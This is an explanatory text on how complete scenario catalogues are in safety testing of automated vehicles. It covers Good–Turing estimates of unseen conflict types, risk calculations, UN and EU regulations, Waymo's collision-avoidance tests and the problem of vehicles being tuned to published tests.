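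The conditions a vehicle meets also differ from the ODD that engineers designed it for. A catalogue can match the written ODD perfectly and still omit a flooded underpass that nobody considered when writing the ODD. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), engineers can identify the relevant conditions on motorways with high confidence, but unknown objects and situations are much more likely in cities.

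In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) estimate how much data it takes to notice a missing category. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must draw to own every kind. For a single category, the calculation is RAND's formula for miles without a death, with the category's share of all scenarios in place of the failure rate. Finding a category with 95 per cent certainty takes about 3,000 recorded scenarios if it makes up 0.1 per cent of all scenarios, and about 30,000 if it makes up 0.01 per cent. Seeing every category at least once takes more, and the group estimates that number by simulating many rounds of draws. Finer categories are rarer, so they need more data.

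The engineer has to decide in advance how rare a category must be for missing it to be acceptable. Roßberg and colleagues define the categories with a neural network rather than with experts, and the network assigns every scenario to the most similar category. The detection step would therefore miss a truly strange event unless someone also checked how poorly it matched its category.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

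The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs no such guess about rarity. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a type not yet seen:

P(unseen type) ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 conflicts (crashes and near-crashes), engineers sort them into types, and 12 types occur only once. Then about 12 / 1,000 = 1.2 per cent of future conflicts should be of types that are not in the records.

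This works because we can treat each of the 1,000 conflicts in turn as the latest to arrive. Its type would have been new only if no other conflict shared it, which is true of 12 of them.

The same method can estimate the share of future conflicts that belong to types seen exactly once. This share is about 2N₂ / n, where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. If N₂ is 9, the share is 1.8 per cent. Including types never seen, about 3 per cent of future conflicts would be of types with at most one recorded example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning, estimating how often a deployed system will meet conditions for which it has fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

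Twelve is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, which here is √30 / 1,000, or about 0.55 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to a little over 2 per cent.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a type. It is 100 per cent if every conflict gets its own type and zero if all conflicts share one. Merging "sofa in the lane" and "ladder in the lane" into "object in the lane" lowers the estimate without making any car safer, and is justified only if the car handles both in the same way.

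*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the underlying model as drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Traffic departs from this in two ways:

- **The draws are not independent.** If one storm floods a district and 40 cars meet deep water, "flood" enters the records as a type seen 40 times. Had each flood involved one car, the records would show more types seen once and the estimate would be higher.
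- **The contents of the urn change.** The fleet moves to a city with trams, electric scooters become popular, winter comes, or other drivers learn that robotaxis always give way. New ADS software changes the conflicts too, because it drives differently.

Expanding to a new city can easily push the share of conflicts that are of unseen types well above the original estimate of 1.2 per cent. Suppose a tenth of next year's conflicts happen in a new city, where 20 per cent are of unseen types. The overall share becomes 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.1 per cent. Engineers could not have predicted this from the first city's records. The estimate is therefore most useful for a service that stays in one area for a long time, and engineers need a new one when the service expands.

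### From unseen situations to a risk

Even full coverage by some count leaves the remaining risk unknown, as Zhao and colleagues stress in their paper on the statistics of scenario-based testing. They define the risk as the probability that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. With a finite list of types, this is the sum over all types of

(share of real scenarios) × (probability that the ADS fails in that type).

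Here is an invented example, using the 1.2 per cent from above:

| Type of conflict | Share of conflicts | Failure rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Cut-in | 28.8% | 0.1% | 0.029% |
| Unseen types | 1.2% | 5% | 0.060% |
| All conflicts | 100% | | 0.096% |

Unseen types cause nearly two thirds of the failures. If engineers made the ADS ten times better at cut-ins, the total would fall only to about 0.07 per cent. The total depends mostly on the 5 per cent, which is a guess because nobody can test a type that nobody has identified.

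Frequency matters for known faults as well. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Driving on ordinary roads finds the frequent faults first, whereas a team that designs ever more exotic scenarios may spend its time on these rare bugs and leave in place a fault that appears every few years.

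### What authorities require

Regulators and standards bodies use designed scenarios for different decisions:

| Document | Where expert knowledge comes in | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (2020) | A short fixed list of motorway tests | Type approval of an automated lane-keeping system |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A minimum list of traffic situations, which the manufacturer extends to suit the ODD | Type approval of fully automated vehicles in small series |
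| German research projects PEGASUS and VVM | A catalogue derived from expert analysis and data | None directly; evidence for a developer's safety case |
| ISO 34502 (2022) | A systematic breakdown of what can disturb perception, traffic or vehicle control | None directly; a developer's own safety evaluation |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (2026) | Scenarios as one part of a safety case | Approval or certification of any ADS |

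The tests in Regulation 157 cover staying in lane, an obstacle in the lane, following another vehicle, a cut-in, a cut-out that reveals a stationary obstacle, and the sensors' field of view. A later version allows the system to change lanes and adds a test for that. The regulation describes the list as a minimum, and the testing body may run any other test within the system's limits. The requirements apply to any combination of speeds, distances and curves within those limits, not just the values in one test.

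EU Regulation 2022/1426 also suggests an overall risk target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This is roughly a third of the American rate in the RAND calculation, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 30 mph. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the target, by driving alone, would take 30 million hours without a death. At that speed, this is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. A small-series manufacturer therefore has to argue from scenario tests and estimated frequencies, which again raises the problem of unseen scenario types.

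PEGASUS developed its method for motorways as an alternative to proving safety by distance driven. VVM, the project behind the A.U.T.O. ontology, then addressed cities. Its criticality analysis is meant to produce a finite catalogue of abstract scenarios and an explicit argument that the catalogue covers the operational domain. ISO 34502 provides a similar breakdown.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the two global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within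 six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

Both rules rely on a safety case from the manufacturer rather than a fixed set of tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

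The draft regulation still includes expert lists, such as the table in Annex 5 of how pedestrians, cyclists and animals behave. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and their group postponed the question. Every catalogue needs a limit on what it covers, and people have to choose that limit. UN guidance on interpreting the rules could make such choices more uniform, and it may be adopted in March 2027.

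Much of the evidence comes from simulation, so authorities also need to know whether to trust the simulator. ISO/PAS 34506, published in November 2026, is the first international scheme for judging this. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers the simulator's performance, development and use in testing. It can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace that regulation's own requirements. A trustworthy simulator removes one source of doubt about the results, but it doesn't make a scenario catalogue more complete.

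### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe the company's scenario testing. The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action, such as a car running a red light in front of the ego vehicle.

The scenarios come from data on human driving and crashes, from Waymo's own test driving, and from experts' knowledge of the system and its ODD. All tests run in simulation. Some use sensor data that Waymo recorded on roads or in scenes staged on a test track, and others use simulated sensor data.

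The reference driver is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober person who is always looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. The model starts to respond when the other road user's behaviour clearly departs from what a driver would expect, so it reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a gradual drift. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 uses fixed thresholds instead.

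To pass, the ADS has to avoid collisions and serious injuries at least as well as NIEON over groups of scenarios, so a pass can hide individual failures. If NIEON avoids 150 of 200 collisions and the ADS avoids 170, the ADS passes even if NIEON avoided ten of the 30 collisions that the ADS did not. Those ten scenarios are the most useful tests for an engineer, because an attentive person could have prevented the crash.

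In a related study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put NIEON and the ADS in the position of the road user who had to respond. NIEON prevented 62.5 per cent of the collisions and the ADS 75 per cent. The sample was small, so the difference is only a few crashes.

Kusano and colleagues argue that after more than ten years of road testing, the collection of scenarios converges on a representative set for a given ODD. The Good–Turing estimate could be used to check this, since the number of types seen only once should shrink relative to the total. The paper covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so these tests were not suited to catching Waymo's failures such as driving into a flood or past a school bus. Waymo also uses several other methods to decide whether to release software.

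### Catalogues in a safety case, and tuning to the test

The best evidence that a finite catalogue can be enough comes from crashes of human-driven vehicles. In 2007, Najm and colleagues at the US Department of Transportation sorted police-reported crashes of cars and light trucks into 37 pre-crash situations, which accounted for more than 99 per cent of them. If so few situations precede nearly all crashes, engineers can test each one thoroughly and an authority can review the list, whereas nobody can review a billion simulated miles in the same way. Westhofen and colleagues add that everyone involved in a safety case needs a shared model and a stated reason for each concept in it.

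But the 37 situations describe how people crash. An ADS that enters a closed construction zone or stops detecting a pedestrian for a second fails in ways that people rarely do, so a list drawn from human crashes gives those failures little weight. A catalogue for an ADS has to add triggering conditions for its sensors and software, which have no comparably long crash record. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* therefore asks engineers either to defend their classification as complete or to justify each exclusion. Reviewers can at least challenge a written list of exclusions.

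The other worry is that manufacturers will build cars to pass the known tests, as has happened in crash testing. In 2012, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with top marks for the driver's side, and only one performed equally well.

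An ADS can be tuned to a test more closely, because a neural network can learn a published scenario almost by heart. This may partly explain the high scores on the public benchmark Bench2Drive. Tuning can improve safety. Drivers did become safer in corner crashes, and an ADS trained on the situations that most often kill people should kill fewer. Tuning does harm when an authority treats the pass rate as evidence about situations that are not on the list.

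Regulation 157 limits the problem by letting testers choose their own test values, but a manufacturer still knows the types of situation. A stronger method is to keep some scenarios secret, including whole types, and compare the results. If an ADS passes 99 per cent of the published tests and 90 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, the difference measures how much it was tuned to the published tests. About 150 secret tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 2 per cent on that kind of test, with 95 per cent confidence. Once the manufacturer learns which secret test the car failed and repairs the fault, that scenario is no longer secret, and the authority needs a new one.
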